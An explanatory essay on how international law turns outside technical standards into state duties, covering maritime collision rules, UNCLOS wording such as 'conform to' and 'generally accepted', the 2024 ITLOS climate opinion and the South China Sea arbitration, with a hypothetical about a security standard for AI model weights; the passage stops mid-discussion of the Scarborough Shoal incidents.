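# How international law turns outside technical standards into duties of states

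## What does it mean for international law to borrow a technical standard?

International law consists of the rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. Many of these rules are broad. For instance, a state must keep the ships under its flag safe and must not let its territory become a source of harm to its neighbours. Technical standards are narrower and set out in detail how to build, run or protect something, including which lights a ship shows after sunset. The people who write them mostly work in specialist agencies, professional societies and industry associations.

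International law borrows a technical standard when a state becomes answerable to other states for meeting it, even though no treaty the state has joined contains the standard's text. The borrowed text is an external standard, meaning a technical norm written outside the treaty or customary rule that gives it legal weight. Borrowing often happens through a rule of reference, which is a treaty clause that requires states to follow, match or consider standards in other instruments.

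### Treaty, custom and consent

There is no world legislature, and Harrison (2007) points out in *Evolution of the law of the sea* that no body can impose laws on a state without its consent, and that lawyers deciding whether something counts as international law usually start from a list in the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The main sources on the list are treaties, custom and general principles of law. It includes court decisions and scholarly writings only as aids to finding the rules.

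The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. The convention is itself a treaty, in force since 1980, with 119 parties by the United Nations' count. A state becomes a party to a treaty by consenting, often through ratification, and must then perform it in good faith. Custom forms without any signature, when states follow a general practice and accept it as law. It then binds states generally, though on the usual view a state is not bound if it objected persistently while the custom was forming.

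Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state that is not a party, unless that state consents. *Article 34*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary, grounds the rule in the sovereignty and independence of states and treats it as the reverse side of the principle that parties must keep their agreements. The rule has exceptions, since a third state can accept an obligation in writing and a treaty rule can bind non-parties by becoming custom. Written acceptance is still a form of consent, but custom strains the consent requirement because it may bind a state that never discussed the rule with anyone.

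The ICJ's list does not include standards from technical bodies. Even if a committee of naval architects agrees on a bulkhead design and every shipyard in the world follows it, no state has thereby promised any other state to use that design. Lawyers use the term soft law for written norms that states or agencies mean as guidance rather than binding obligation. A state that ignores such a norm has not, for that reason alone, broken international law, but soft law can still have influence. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopts non-binding resolutions on how to interpret its technical regulations. Harrison argues that these resolutions cannot be dismissed entirely, because the parties to a treaty have the power to interpret it authoritatively.

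### The rules of the road at sea

Treaty drafters sometimes avoid the difficulty by copying the standard into the treaty. The rules for preventing collisions between ships show why drafters often prefer not to do this, and they also led to the first modern rule of reference.

These rules grew out of seafarers' practice. Harley, in *The Collision Regulations 1972*, dates the first statutory regulations for British ships to 1846 and a complete British code to 1863. The other maritime nations then adopted that code. In 1889 delegates from 21 countries met in Washington with collision rules first on their agenda, according to *The International Marine Conference*, an account of the meeting. Revisions followed in 1929 and 1948. Throughout, each government put the rules into force by its own legislation and could in principle have enacted different ones.

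Manley Hudson, an American jurist on the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies and develops international law, wanted all governments to adopt the rules of the road at sea as amended in 1948. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 64th meeting* (1950), he told his colleagues that the rules "were not in the nature of international conventions" and that their international application was not compulsory. He found this alarming because any ship on the high seas was in danger if every other ship could navigate as it pleased. He knew of no other subject of such international importance that states had left to the mere agreement of their national laws.

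J. P. A. François, who was preparing the Commission's work on the high seas, replied that the problem was already being solved. He said that states had been able to ratify the collision rules separately since a conference in London in 1948. The conference's record, Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Final Act of the International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea* (1954), only partly supports him. The delegates approved new collision regulations but decided not to annex them to the safety convention they were opening for signature. They asked the British government to circulate the regulations, wait for "substantial unanimity" among governments, and then set a starting date with at least a year's notice. Only governments that had agreed to accept the rules would apply them. The rules took effect on 1 January 1954, more than five years after the conference. They were therefore not yet in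 force when Hudson spoke in July 1950, and under the conference's terms, a government that did not accept them would have no duty to apply them even after they took effect.

Harrison gives some reason to think that Hudson overstated the gap, since states had by then accepted certain uniform navigation standards as custom. But custom is poorly suited to such technical detail. The 1948 regulations define a "prolonged blast" of the whistle as one of four to six seconds. States would be unlikely to settle on that figure through general practice, and even less likely to revise it promptly when ships change. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, in *The Normative Porosity of the UN Convention* (2025), gives much the same explanation of why rules of reference arose, which is that lawyers thought the formation of custom could not cope with the number of technicalities and the pace of change.

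Writing the details into the treaty has its own drawbacks. The drafters may lack the expertise, as the Commission's chairman, Georges Scelle, conceded in 1950 when he said the Commission was "quite unable to draw up a series of technical rules". Treaties are also hard to update uniformly. An amendment generally binds only the parties that accept it, so a slow or reluctant government stays on the old text while others move to the new one. This is a minor problem for some subjects but dangerous for collision rules, because two approaching ships need to follow the same edition.

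Ricardo Alfaro, another member, suggested that the Commission state a general principle of minimum safety and leave the technical details to a special convention. Hudson called this premature, and Scelle found the principle too self-evident to be very useful. Yet the Commission ended up with a similar split between principle and technical detail, though it had to add a way of identifying which outside rules counted.

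The International Law Commission's 1955 draft used shipping tonnage as the test. *Summary record of the 322nd meeting* (1955) records the reasoning that a state with a large merchant fleet had a much greater interest in safety regulations than a state with a small one. In 1956 a majority replaced tonnage with a looser phrase, "internationally accepted standards". In its commentary to the 1956 draft, published by the United Nations, the Commission explained that the phrase also covered regulations produced by international co-operation but not confirmed by a formal treaty, particularly those on signals. The same draft extended the duty from signals and collisions to crews, construction and seaworthiness, partly because ships were being transferred to the flags of states that lacked such regulations or did not enforce them.

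Governments kept the device when they met in Geneva in 1958 but changed the wording. Article 10 of the resulting treaty, the *1958 Convention on the High Seas* (Centre for International Law, 1958), requires every state to take the measures necessary for safety at sea on ships under its flag. In doing so, the state must "conform to generally accepted international standards" and take any steps needed to ensure their observance. The article has no list of standards and no annex. Harrison points out that the collision rules were then in a non-binding instrument, so Article 10 created a legal obligation to follow them as well as promoting uniformity.

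Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers it beyond serious argument that the equivalent clauses in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) bypass the consent that treaty and custom ordinarily require. The American jurist Louis Sohn, whom he cites, took the milder view that a state consents indirectly by accepting the convention that contains the clause. Sohn's view is easier to reconcile with the Vienna Convention. A party to the High Seas Convention has agreed to follow a class of standards without having seen every standard in it. A state outside the convention has not agreed even to that, and Article 10, as a treaty clause, does not bind it.

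### Which edition of the standard?

Technical bodies revise their standards, so a drafter who borrows one must decide how a revision will affect the treaty duty. A static reference ties the duty to one edition. If the 1958 convention had simply required states to apply the collision rules "as amended in 1948", in Hudson's phrase, it would still have required the 1948 text after the 1972 revision.

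A dynamic reference follows the standard as it changes. Article 25 of the 1958 High Seas Convention, for example, requires states to prevent pollution from the dumping of radioactive waste, taking into account any standards that competent international organisations "may" formulate. Those standards include some that did not yet exist in 1958.

Article 10 gives no date either. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho reads its successors in UNCLOS as dynamic, meaning that updated standards apply once they are generally accepted, without any amendment to the convention. Under a static reference, a government knows exactly what it has signed, but the text gradually becomes outdated. A dynamic reference stays current, but states lose control because whoever revises the standard also revises their obligations. Some treaties reduce this loss of control through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds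 the parties after a set period unless enough of them object.

### Standards that no clause mentions

An outside standard can also matter where no rule of reference exists, and two further concepts explain how.

Due diligence is a duty to take the care that can reasonably be expected of a state to prevent harm, not to guarantee that none occurs. The ICJ relied on it in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The Court said states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm so far as possible (quoted in a University of Auckland commentary). Under the opinion, for example, parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence when they take climate measures (summarised by the American Society of International Law). This duty leaves open what is reasonable in a given industry, and a respected technical standard is an obvious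 place for a judge to look.

Systemic integration is a method of reading treaties. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter takes into account other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The name "systemic integration" owes much to an influential article by Campbell McLachlan; Cavalcanti de Mello Filho calls the method "systemic interpretation". In the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States, the ICJ read the word "necessary" in a treaty of friendship and commerce in the light of the law on the use of force. Judge Higgins objected that the Court had used interpretation to displace the law it was supposed to apply. A non-binding standard is not a rule of international law that applies between the parties, so Article 31(3)(c) does not cover it until something else has made it binding.

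### The state's duty and the company's duty

The duties described so far fall on states. A shipowner cannot breach Article 10, because the article places no duties on shipowners. Their duties come from national law, which the flag state has to enact.

Article 27 of the High Seas Convention makes this second step explicit by requiring every state to pass legislation that makes it a punishable offence to break a submarine cable wilfully or through culpable negligence. The state owes this duty to other states, while the people on board the ship have a duty under the state's statute not to break cables. Due diligence can have the same structure. The law firm Freshfields notes in *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations* that the climate duties the Court recognised include regulating private actors.

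Either duty can exist without the other. If a state never passes the law, it breaches the treaty and cannot use the gap in its own law as an excuse, but its companies can carry on lawfully. Conversely, on Hudson's account, a captain before 1958 could commit an offence under national collision rules even though the flag state had no international duty to adopt them.

### A standard for guarding AI model weights

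Suppose that a research institute with no treaty mandate publishes a security standard for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the standard covers matters such as who may access the servers and how the developer detects copying. Documents roughly like this already exist. Suppose also that a company develops a powerful model in its home state, which has legal authority over the company. The home state has much the same relationship to the developer as a flag state has to its ships.

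On the day of publication the standard binds neither of them. The company may adopt it voluntarily. The home state may write it into national law, as Britain did with its collision code in 1863, and still owe nothing to other states. An international duty on the home state could arise by several routes:

- The home state joins a treaty with a rule of reference that names the standard, or that covers it with a general phrase such as "generally accepted" standards.
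- The home state joins a treaty that places the standard in a technical annex, and the parties update the annex by tacit acceptance.
- The home state joins a treaty on the model of civil aviation, under which it follows the standard unless it gives notice that its own rules differ.
- A trade agreement obliges the home state to base its regulations on international standards, and the institute's standard qualifies as one.
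- Another state supplies something that developers need, such as advanced chips, and makes the standard a condition of its agreement with the home state.
- A court that must decide whether the home state took due care against theft uses the standard as its measure of reasonable care.
- A binding rule takes up the standard, and a tribunal then reads the home state's other treaty duties in the light of that rule.
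- States follow the standard so widely, and accept it as law so clearly, that it becomes custom.

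## How strongly does each wording in the law of the sea bind a state to outside standards?

A rule of reference can bind a state closely to an outside standard or hardly at all, usually depending on the verb. UNCLOS illustrates this well because its drafters used many different verbs. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites 14 of its articles as referring to outside technical norms. Some require states to "conform to" the norms, while others only require states to take them "into account".

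The drafters were less careful with their nouns, writing "regulations, procedures and practices" in one place and "global rules and standards" in another. Budislav Vukas, a former judge whom Cavalcanti de Mello Filho quotes, explained that the clauses dealt with contexts too different for uniform terminology. Early commentators still tried to give each noun its own meaning, for instance by reserving "rules" for binding norms and letting "standards" cover non-binding ones as well.

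The verbs now have a more authoritative interpretation. On 21 May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court that UNCLOS created, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties to limit marine pollution from greenhouse gases, at the request of a commission of small island states. ITLOS (2024) interpreted how much each clause on pollution from land, from ships and through the atmosphere requires. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one was unanimous. The ICJ also said in 2025 that it should give "great weight" to the Tribunal's interpretation of UNCLOS, a statement the Tribunal's president quotes in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar, 2026).

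### A uniform rule: "conform to"

Under Article 94(5) of UNCLOS, a flag state taking measures for safety at sea "is required to conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices" and to secure their observance. The state must therefore match its own rules to the outside ones and get its ships to follow them. "Conform" is the strongest verb UNCLOS uses to bind states to outside standards. Both the verb and the duty to secure observance were already in Article 10 of the 1958 High Seas Convention, which Article 94(5) succeeded.

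Collision rules need a verb this strong. When two powered ships meet head-on, the international regulations require each to turn to starboard. A flag state that ordered its ships to turn to port could not defend the order as equally safe or stricter. In *The Duty to Respect Generally Accepted International Standards*, the American scholar Bernard Oxman (1991) extended the point to the whole duty, writing that its purpose is "to establish uniform practice".

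Uniformity matters much less for other safety rules. Article 94 also covers the construction, equipment and crews of ships, and a ship with a stronger bulkhead than the rules require endangers nobody. For rules like that, "conform to" probably means "meet" rather than "copy", though ITLOS did not address Article 94(5) when it ranked the pollution clauses by how strongly they bind states.

It is also unsettled how many instruments the article brings in. In 2024, in a case against Mexico over the ship *Zheng He*, Luxembourg argued before ITLOS that these instruments include the main treaty on ship safety and the Maritime Labour Convention. The Tribunal noted the argument but did not address it, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho.

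### A floor for flag states

Article 211, in Part XII of the United Nations convention (*Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*), deals with pollution from ships. Its second paragraph requires flag states to adopt laws against such pollution that "at least have the same effect as" generally accepted international rules and standards. ITLOS read this as a minimum and confirmed that a state may go further. Pollution laws do not need to be as uniform as collision rules, because a stricter pollution law for one fleet does not endanger other ships.

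The word "effect" also appears to leave the flag state some choice of method. A state could depart from the text of an international rule if its own law kept just as much oil out of the sea. An AI security treaty with a minimum standard worded this way might let a home state replace a rule on staff access with another safeguard that protected model weights equally well. The wording "conform to" would leave less room for such substitutions.

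Articles 208 and 210 require national laws to be "no less effective" than international ones. This wording seems as strong as that of Article 211(2), since both set a minimum based on results. The articles do differ in which outside norms count. Article 210, on dumping waste at sea, refers to "the global rules and standards". Article 208, on oil platforms and other seabed activities under a coastal state's jurisdiction, refers to "international rules, standards and recommended practices and procedures". It lacks the words "generally accepted" and includes recommended practices, so, read literally, it turns a recommendation into a legal minimum for every coastal state with an offshore industry.

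### A ceiling for coastal states

The same shipping standards also limit what a state may demand of other countries' ships. Article 21(2) applies in the territorial sea, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles where the coastal state is sovereign. The state's laws may not regulate the "design, construction, manning or equipment" of passing foreign ships unless they are "giving effect to" generally accepted international rules or standards. Article 211(5) applies in the exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. It prevents all of the coastal state's laws on pollution from ships, including laws on discharges, from going beyond the generally accepted rules and standards.

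"Giving effect to" is hard to place on a scale from strong to weak. Under Article 211(5), coastal states "may" legislate, so they are not obliged to do anything. But if they do legislate, their laws cannot be stricter than the international standard.

This ceiling came out of the bargain over the exclusive economic zone, which Cavalcanti de Mello Filho describes as a "hard-fought compromise" between, broadly, developing states and maritime powers. Coastal states wanted control over a wide band of sea, where an oil spill could end up on their beaches. Shipping states wanted their fleets to keep moving through it. A tanker may pass a dozen coasts on one voyage, and it cannot change its hull or crew at each boundary. The convention let coastal states make pollution laws for the zone, but they had to take the content of those laws from international standards. ITLOS regards the IMO, where shipping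 states also have a say, as the competent organisation for these standards.

Coastal states needed a treaty to give them power over foreign ships in the exclusive economic zone because those ships enjoy freedom of navigation there. Heidar cites the *Norstar* case between Panama and Italy, which concerned a tanker that had refuelled yachts on the high seas. ITLOS held that a state breaches this freedom if it subjects a foreign ship's activities on the high seas to its own jurisdiction, unless a treaty expressly allows it. The Tribunal also confirmed that the freedom extends to the exclusive economic zone. Article 211(5) therefore both gives the coastal state its authority and limits it.

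The minimum set by Article 211(2) can be seen as what coastal states got in exchange for limits on their own powers. A coastal state could not write its own hull rules for passing tankers, but every flag state in the convention promised to legislate at least up to the international level. When a tighter standard becomes generally accepted, it raises both what flag states must require and what coastal states may require.

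Coastal states kept several ways round the ceiling:

- In the territorial sea they may regulate discharges more strictly, provided they do not hamper innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass through peacefully.
- They may set their own anti-pollution conditions for entry to their ports, but must publicise them and notify the IMO.
- They may ask the IMO to approve special rules for a part of the exclusive economic zone with unusual ecological or traffic conditions. The IMO has 12 months to decide, and even with its approval the coastal state may not impose its own design or equipment standards.
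- In waters that ice covers for most of the year, they may make their own non-discriminatory pollution laws, with due regard to navigation and the best available scientific evidence.

The convention also limits enforcement. If a coastal state has clear grounds to believe that a passing ship has broken pollution rules in the exclusive economic zone, it may at first only ask the ship for information. It may inspect the ship if a substantial discharge has caused or threatens significant pollution and the ship refuses to answer or gives plainly wrong answers. It may detain the ship only if there is "clear objective evidence" of a discharge causing or threatening major damage.

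### Consideration without adoption

The weakest wording applies to pollution from land (Article 207) and through the air (Article 212). States must legislate "taking into account internationally agreed rules, standards and recommended practices and procedures". ITLOS held that a state must "in good faith, give due consideration to" these norms, but does not have to adopt them in its national law.

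The class of norms is very wide and includes both binding and non-binding texts. The Tribunal's examples include the UN climate convention, the Paris Agreement and the carbon-offsetting scheme for international aviation. The verb may be weak partly because most land-based pollution comes from factories, farms and drains inside a state's own territory, where governments guard their freedom closely. Article 207 also directs states to consider the economic capacity of developing countries when drawing up international standards on land-based pollution.

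A duty to consider still requires something of a state. A government with no record of having looked at an agreed standard would struggle to show good faith, but one that studied it and gave reasons for choosing something else would probably have met the duty. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho calls the Tribunal's reference to the climate treaties here "practically irrelevant". He sees more potential in the second paragraphs of the same articles, which require states to take other measures "as may be necessary". A tribunal could use the Paris Agreement to decide what is necessary, and the resulting duty would bind states more strongly than a duty to consider.

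A weak verb in one clause does not remove a state's other duties. ITLOS said that states must in any case comply with the agreed rules that already bind them. It read Articles 207, 211 and 212 together with the general duty in Article 194 to take all necessary measures against marine pollution. That is a duty of due diligence, and the Tribunal warned that such duties can be "highly demanding".

### Standards that already bind

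The enforcement articles refer to "applicable international rules and standards". Articles 213 and 222 require states to implement them against pollution from land and through the air, and Article 217 requires flag states to ensure that their ships comply with them. ITLOS held that "applicable" rules are those that already bind the state concerned, by treaty or custom. The word therefore brings in no new standards. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho supports this reading from context, arguing that if Article 213 made a state implement the norms that Article 207 only requires it to consider, its freedom under Article 207 to depart from them would be meaningless.

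ITLOS nevertheless held that a state bound by the rules in a climate treaty can breach these articles of UNCLOS, as well as the treaty, if it fails to take measures to implement those rules. This matters because UNCLOS has compulsory dispute settlement, which means that, with some exceptions, one party can take another to a court or arbitral tribunal without its consent to that case. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho suggests that a state could use this procedure to complain that another's climate plan falls short of the "ambitious efforts" required by the Paris Agreement, so far as the plan concerns marine pollution. By his count, Yemen was the only UNCLOS party outside that agreement.

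In academic writing, the abbreviation GAIRS (generally accepted international rules and standards) can obscure these distinctions. Longo's *Beyond Climate Change Obligations* (2025) uses it for everything that a rule of reference can bring in, including non-binding guidelines. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho extends it to the norms in Articles 207 and 212. ITLOS distinguished between "generally accepted", "internationally agreed" and "applicable", and anyone who treats them as the same is likely to overstate what Article 207 requires.

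### Does the standard itself bind?

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of a rule of reference on the standard it refers to. On one view, the standard becomes part of the treaty duty. Oxman wrote of a duty to "respect" the standards, and treated a true standard as a precise rule of conduct for states to observe and enforce uniformly. Judge Paik of ITLOS explained the legal reasoning in a 2015 separate opinion in a case about illegal fishing. As Heidar summarises the opinion, outside rules apply to states because UNCLOS incorporates them, even if they are not binding on their own.

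Cavalcanti de Mello Filho disagrees. He regards the standards as generally "only benchmarks" for performing duties that the convention itself contains. On his reading, a state must base its laws on the standards to some degree, but the convention does not bind it to the standards themselves. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and he seems to need one for the *South China Sea* case (2016). He reports without objection that the arbitrators treated the collision regulations as incorporated through Article 94(5) and found that China had violated six of them.

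How strongly a state is bound probably depends on the clause. Article 94(5) requires states to secure the observance of the outside regulations, so ships have to follow those regulations themselves. Article 211(2) requires the state's own "laws and regulations" to reach the required level, which fits the idea of the outside standard as a benchmark. Under Article 207, a state may fall short of the standard after considering it properly, so the standard is not even a minimum.

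The choice matters most when a tribunal has to decide whether a state has committed a breach. Suppose a government patrol boat cuts dangerously across the path of a foreign ship. The tribunal can find a breach by comparing the manoeuvre with the collision rule if that rule is part of the treaty duty. But if the rule is only a benchmark for legislation, a state with flawless navigation laws could reply that it had done what the convention required, and the tribunal would have to find some failure in how the state supervised its crews. This problem rarely arises under the pollution clauses, because Article 236 exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service.

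The two views differ less for private ships. Heidar explains that when a ship pollutes or fishes illegally, its flag state is responsible only for its own lack of due diligence, such as failing to prohibit the conduct, monitor its fleet or investigate reports. Judge Paik himself used Article 94(5) to specify what this duty requires, which comes close to using the outside rules as a benchmark. By the same reasoning, if model weights were stolen from a developer, a state complaining under a treaty with such a clause would have to identify something the developer's home state had failed to do, because the theft alone would not put that state in breach.

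Incorporation would also widen what a tribunal can decide. Under the compulsory procedure, an UNCLOS tribunal hears only disputes about the interpretation or application of the convention, which include disputes about a standard that has become part of it. If the standard is only a benchmark, the tribunal can consult it but can rule only on the duty in the convention. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that for the climate treaties under Articles 207 and 212, that duty is strictly only to take the treaties into account.

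### One ship standard under every wording

In 2011 the IMO amended Annex VI of MARPOL, its main convention on pollution from ships, to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The amendments include a design rule for new ships, which limits the carbon dioxide they emit per tonne of capacity per nautical mile. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule is generally accepted and that its limit for one type of ship is 10 grams. A flag state might set no limit, a weaker limit of 12 grams or a stricter limit of 8 grams.

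| Wording | No limit | 12 grams | 8 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| "conform to" (Article 94(5)), if this were a safety rule | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach, since a ship that meets 8 grams also meets 10 |
| "at least have the same effect as" (Article 211(2)) | Breach, unless other laws achieve the same effect | Breach, unless other laws make up the difference | No breach |
| "no less effective" (Articles 208 and 210), if they covered ship design | As under Article 211(2) | As under Article 211(2) | No breach |
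| "giving effect to" (Articles 21(2) and 211(5)) | No duty on the flag state | No duty on the flag state | No duty on the flag state |
| "taking into account" (Article 212) | Breach if the state never considered the rule, or has no law on such pollution at all | No breach after good-faith consideration | No breach after good-faith consideration |
| "applicable" (Article 217), for a party to Annex VI | Breach of Article 217 and of Annex VI | Breach of Article 217 and of Annex VI | No breach, but the state must enforce its own limit |

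More than one row applies to the real rule, because ITLOS cited the 2011 amendments under both Article 211 and Article 212. A flag state with a 12-gram limit could satisfy Article 212 by considering the IMO's figure in good faith and still breach Article 211(2). If the state stayed out of Annex VI, the rule would not be "applicable" to it under Article 217, but Article 211(2) would still require a law with the same effect, and Article 217 would require the state to enforce that law.

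The state with the 8-gram limit can apply it to its own fleet, but the ceiling prevents it from applying that limit to foreign ships passing through its territorial sea or exclusive economic zone. The strictest limit it can set for those ships is 10 grams. It could still make 8 grams a condition of entry to its ports, and a shipowner who wanted to trade there would have to build ships that meet that limit.

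## When is a standard "generally accepted", and can it bind a state that never agreed to it?

The comparison of carbon limits relied on the assumption that the 10-gram rule was "generally accepted", a term UNCLOS does not define. If the rule were not generally accepted, Article 211(2) would not hold a flag state outside MARPOL's Annex VI to it.

On 23 May 1980 the IMO asked the chair of the conference's drafting committee what "generally accepted" meant. It wanted to know whether a standard qualified once a competent international body or a diplomatic conference had adopted it, or only if it was in a treaty that was in force. The convention that states adopted two years later leaves the question open. Harrison cites a committee of the International Law Association (ILA), a worldwide society of international lawyers, which concluded in 2000 that the drafters had kept the wording vague on purpose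 to avoid upsetting the balance they had struck. Lawyers have since proposed at least five tests for when a standard is generally accepted.

### Entry into force

Valenzuela argued in 1984 that a standard becomes generally accepted once the treaty containing it enters into force. An IMO treaty enters into force only after a set number of states have joined and together hold a set share of the world's merchant tonnage. Valenzuela thought these conditions were meant to secure general acceptance. Valenzuela's test is the easiest to apply, and the only one that gives a date any government or shipowner can look up.

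But the conditions differ a good deal between treaties. UNCLOS had 169 parties in May 2024, according to Just Security's *What to Watch for Following Historic Climate Opinion from 'The Oceans Court'*. The table compares the number of states each treaty needed with that total. SOLAS is the main convention on ship safety.

| Treaty | States needed | As a share of 169 | World tonnage needed | Tonnage that may still be outside |
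|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | 25 | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| MARPOL | 15 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| Anti-Fouling Convention (2001), on harmful hull coatings | 25 | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| Ballast Water Convention (2004) | 30 | 18% | 35% | 65% |

Valenzuela's argument relied on a threshold of half the world's tonnage, which only the two older treaties have. The Anti-Fouling Convention could enter into force even if 144 of the 169 UNCLOS parties, and flag states with three quarters of the world's tonnage, had not accepted it. Under Valenzuela's test, it would still set the legal minimum for every UNCLOS party's fleet from the day it entered into force. Timagenis, who wrote a book on marine pollution in 1980, warned of this danger that "small minorities could impose their wishes on other states".

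Harrison also bases an objection on the text of UNCLOS, which refers to "generally accepted" standards in some articles and "applicable" ones in others. He takes "applicable" to imply a lower level of acceptance, and argues that the distinction would disappear if every treaty in force were generally accepted. This objection is much weaker since ITLOS held that "applicable" standards are those already binding on the state concerned. Under that reading, a treaty could become generally accepted on the day it entered into force and still be applicable only to its parties.

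A more serious problem is that Valenzuela's test covers only treaties. It would have excluded the collision rules, the main example for Article 10 of the High Seas Convention, because they were not in a treaty when governments adopted the article.

The choice of test hardly matters for the best-established treaties. Harrison gives figures from about 2005, when parties to SOLAS had 98.5 per cent of world tonnage, parties to the 1972 collision regulations had 97.6 per cent, and parties to MARPOL's two compulsory annexes had 97 per cent. He thinks such figures leave little doubt that these treaties are generally accepted. Measuring by tonnage can still give a very different result from counting states, since the 56 states then outside MARPOL had only about 3 per cent of world tonnage between them.

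MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution, was a harder case at that time. States adopted it in 1997, and it entered into force on 19 May 2005. Valenzuela's test would have made it generally accepted on that date, even though its parties had only about 60 per cent of world tonnage that January. The UN General Assembly seems to have been more cautious. In 2005 and 2006 it called on all states, whether or not they were parties, to implement a code on ship and port security and the related amendments to SOLAS, but its 2006 resolution only encouraged states to join Annex VI.

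### Custom

Van Reenen proposed the strictest test in an early study of these clauses, published in 1981. A standard would be generally accepted only if it met the criteria for a worldwide rule of customary law. This test respects the ICJ's warning in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 against lightly presuming that a state is bound by an instrument it has not formally accepted.

Hakapää, who wrote another early book on marine pollution, replied that the test makes the clause redundant, because customary standards already bind states without a treaty. Harrison suggests that the clause could at least confirm that certain standards have become custom, while acknowledging that they may change.

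If a standard had to be customary law to count as "generally accepted", as van Reenen argued, the treaty clause referring to it would still add a little. A persistent objector is exempt from a customary rule, but the clause would bind it anyway. The clause would also let an UNCLOS tribunal hear a dispute about the rule. But these are small gains, given that lawyers invented such clauses because custom could not keep up with technical detail. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho calls van Reenen's reading "virtually unsupported nowadays". A 1991 handbook edited by Dupuy and Vignes did not require custom, though it still required a "very high" degree of acceptance.

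### Practice, agreement or enforcement

Most other writers accept standards that fall short of custom, but they disagree about what evidence shows general acceptance. Timagenis, Hakapää and the ILA committee look at whether states follow the standard in practice, with a lower threshold than for custom. The ILA committee treated the nature and status of the instrument that contains the standard as secondary. This approach can include a resolution that nearly every fleet follows and may exclude a treaty that its parties ignore. Vukas defended such a broad reading as consistent with the drafters' intentions and with the different wording they used for other sources of pollution.

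"Less than custom" gives a government little guidance. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho agrees that practice is a primary indicator and that "generally accepted" does not require both elements of custom, general practice and acceptance as law. Neither he nor the ILA committee, in the passage he quotes, specifies a figure for how much practice is enough.

Sohn argued instead that "generally accepted" implies acceptance by "a preponderant majority of states, including almost all states with any special interest" in the rule, and that they must have accepted it as a fair balance of everyone's interests. He thought this usually happened by consensus at an international organisation or a diplomatic conference. The condition about special interests meets Timagenis's concern, because it prevents a small group from establishing a standard over the opposition of the main shipping nations. It also gives those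 nations something close to a veto. The International Law Commission's abandoned tonnage test rested on a similar idea.

Harrison leans towards Sohn. He notes that the IMO's committees rarely vote, and that industry and states outside a treaty help draft its standards. He treats consensus reached this way as evidence of wide support for the standard. But he does not think adoption alone is enough, and looks for signs that states regard the standard as law. For a non-binding text to count, he wants some indication that its drafters meant it to govern conduct or that states generally comply with it.

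Oxman would give little weight to statements at conferences and in international organisations, because relying on them would let those bodies legislate, which states never meant them to do. He looks for actual enforcement. His worry is reasonable, since governments sometimes agree to texts they have no plan to apply. But under his test, a standard could become generally accepted only after years of inspections and penalties. Flag states that enforce very little would also be helping to keep the standard from binding them, and the clauses on substandard ships were aimed at these states.

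The disagreement could matter even more for a security standard on AI model weights, because few states are home to companies that train the most powerful models. A hundred governments without such a company could endorse the standard while taking on almost no burden. Their endorsement might be enough if only the number of states mattered. Sohn's test would also require nearly all the home states of the leading developers to accept the standard, and Oxman's would require those states to be enforcing it.

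### What the law of the sea tribunal said in 2024

ITLOS discussed the phrase "generally accepted" in paragraph 280 of its climate opinion, while interpreting Article 211(2). It noted that the convention does not define the phrase, and said that generally accepted rules and standards "may refer to" those in international legal instruments "accepted by a sufficiently large number of States".

The tribunal did not say how many states are enough, and it did not mention entry into force, custom or enforcement. Its wording is closest to Sohn's test without the condition about specially interested states, and it measures acceptance by the number of states rather than ships. "Accepted" could mean formally ratified, which is how states normally accept a legal instrument, or it could include support shown in other ways.

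It is also unclear whether non-binding texts can qualify. In *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law*, Rioseco (2025) says the tribunal dealt diligently with the legal status of outside instruments when it read the rules of reference. But the tribunal settled the point only for "internationally agreed" and "applicable" rules, not for "generally accepted" ones. The term "legal instruments" suggests treaties, but the Commission meant its original phrase to cover regulations outside treaties as well.

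Paragraph 280 is firmer about where a standard must come from. Under Article 211(2), the IMO or a general diplomatic conference must have established it. An industry association's standard would therefore not qualify under this article, even if every shipowner followed it. Article 94(5) does not specify a source. Harrison thinks rules of reference can also bring in standards from other UN bodies, such as the International Labour Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

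Immediately after setting out these conditions, the tribunal cited the 2011 and 2021 amendments to Annex VI. It probably cited them there because it considered them generally accepted, though it did not say so outright or count the parties. If this reading is right, the annex's status went from doubtful in 2005 to generally accepted by 2024, without any change to the text of UNCLOS.

### The near-collisions at Scarborough Shoal

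According to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, the only significant case law on the phrase "generally accepted" seems to be the *South China Sea* arbitration. The Philippines brought the case against China in January 2013 under the compulsory procedure in UNCLOS, and the arbitrators gave their final award on 12 July 2016. The Philippines' thirteenth claim was that China had operated its law enforcement ships in a dangerous manner near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim, causing a serious risk of collision with Philippine vessels.

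The steering rules are in the 1972 collision regulations, not in UNCLOS. China joined the regulations in 1980, but the Philippines joined only in 2013, after the 2012 incidents. China therefore owed the Philippines no duty under the regulations when the incidents took place, so the Philippines relied instead on Article 94(5) of UNCLOS, to which both states were parties.

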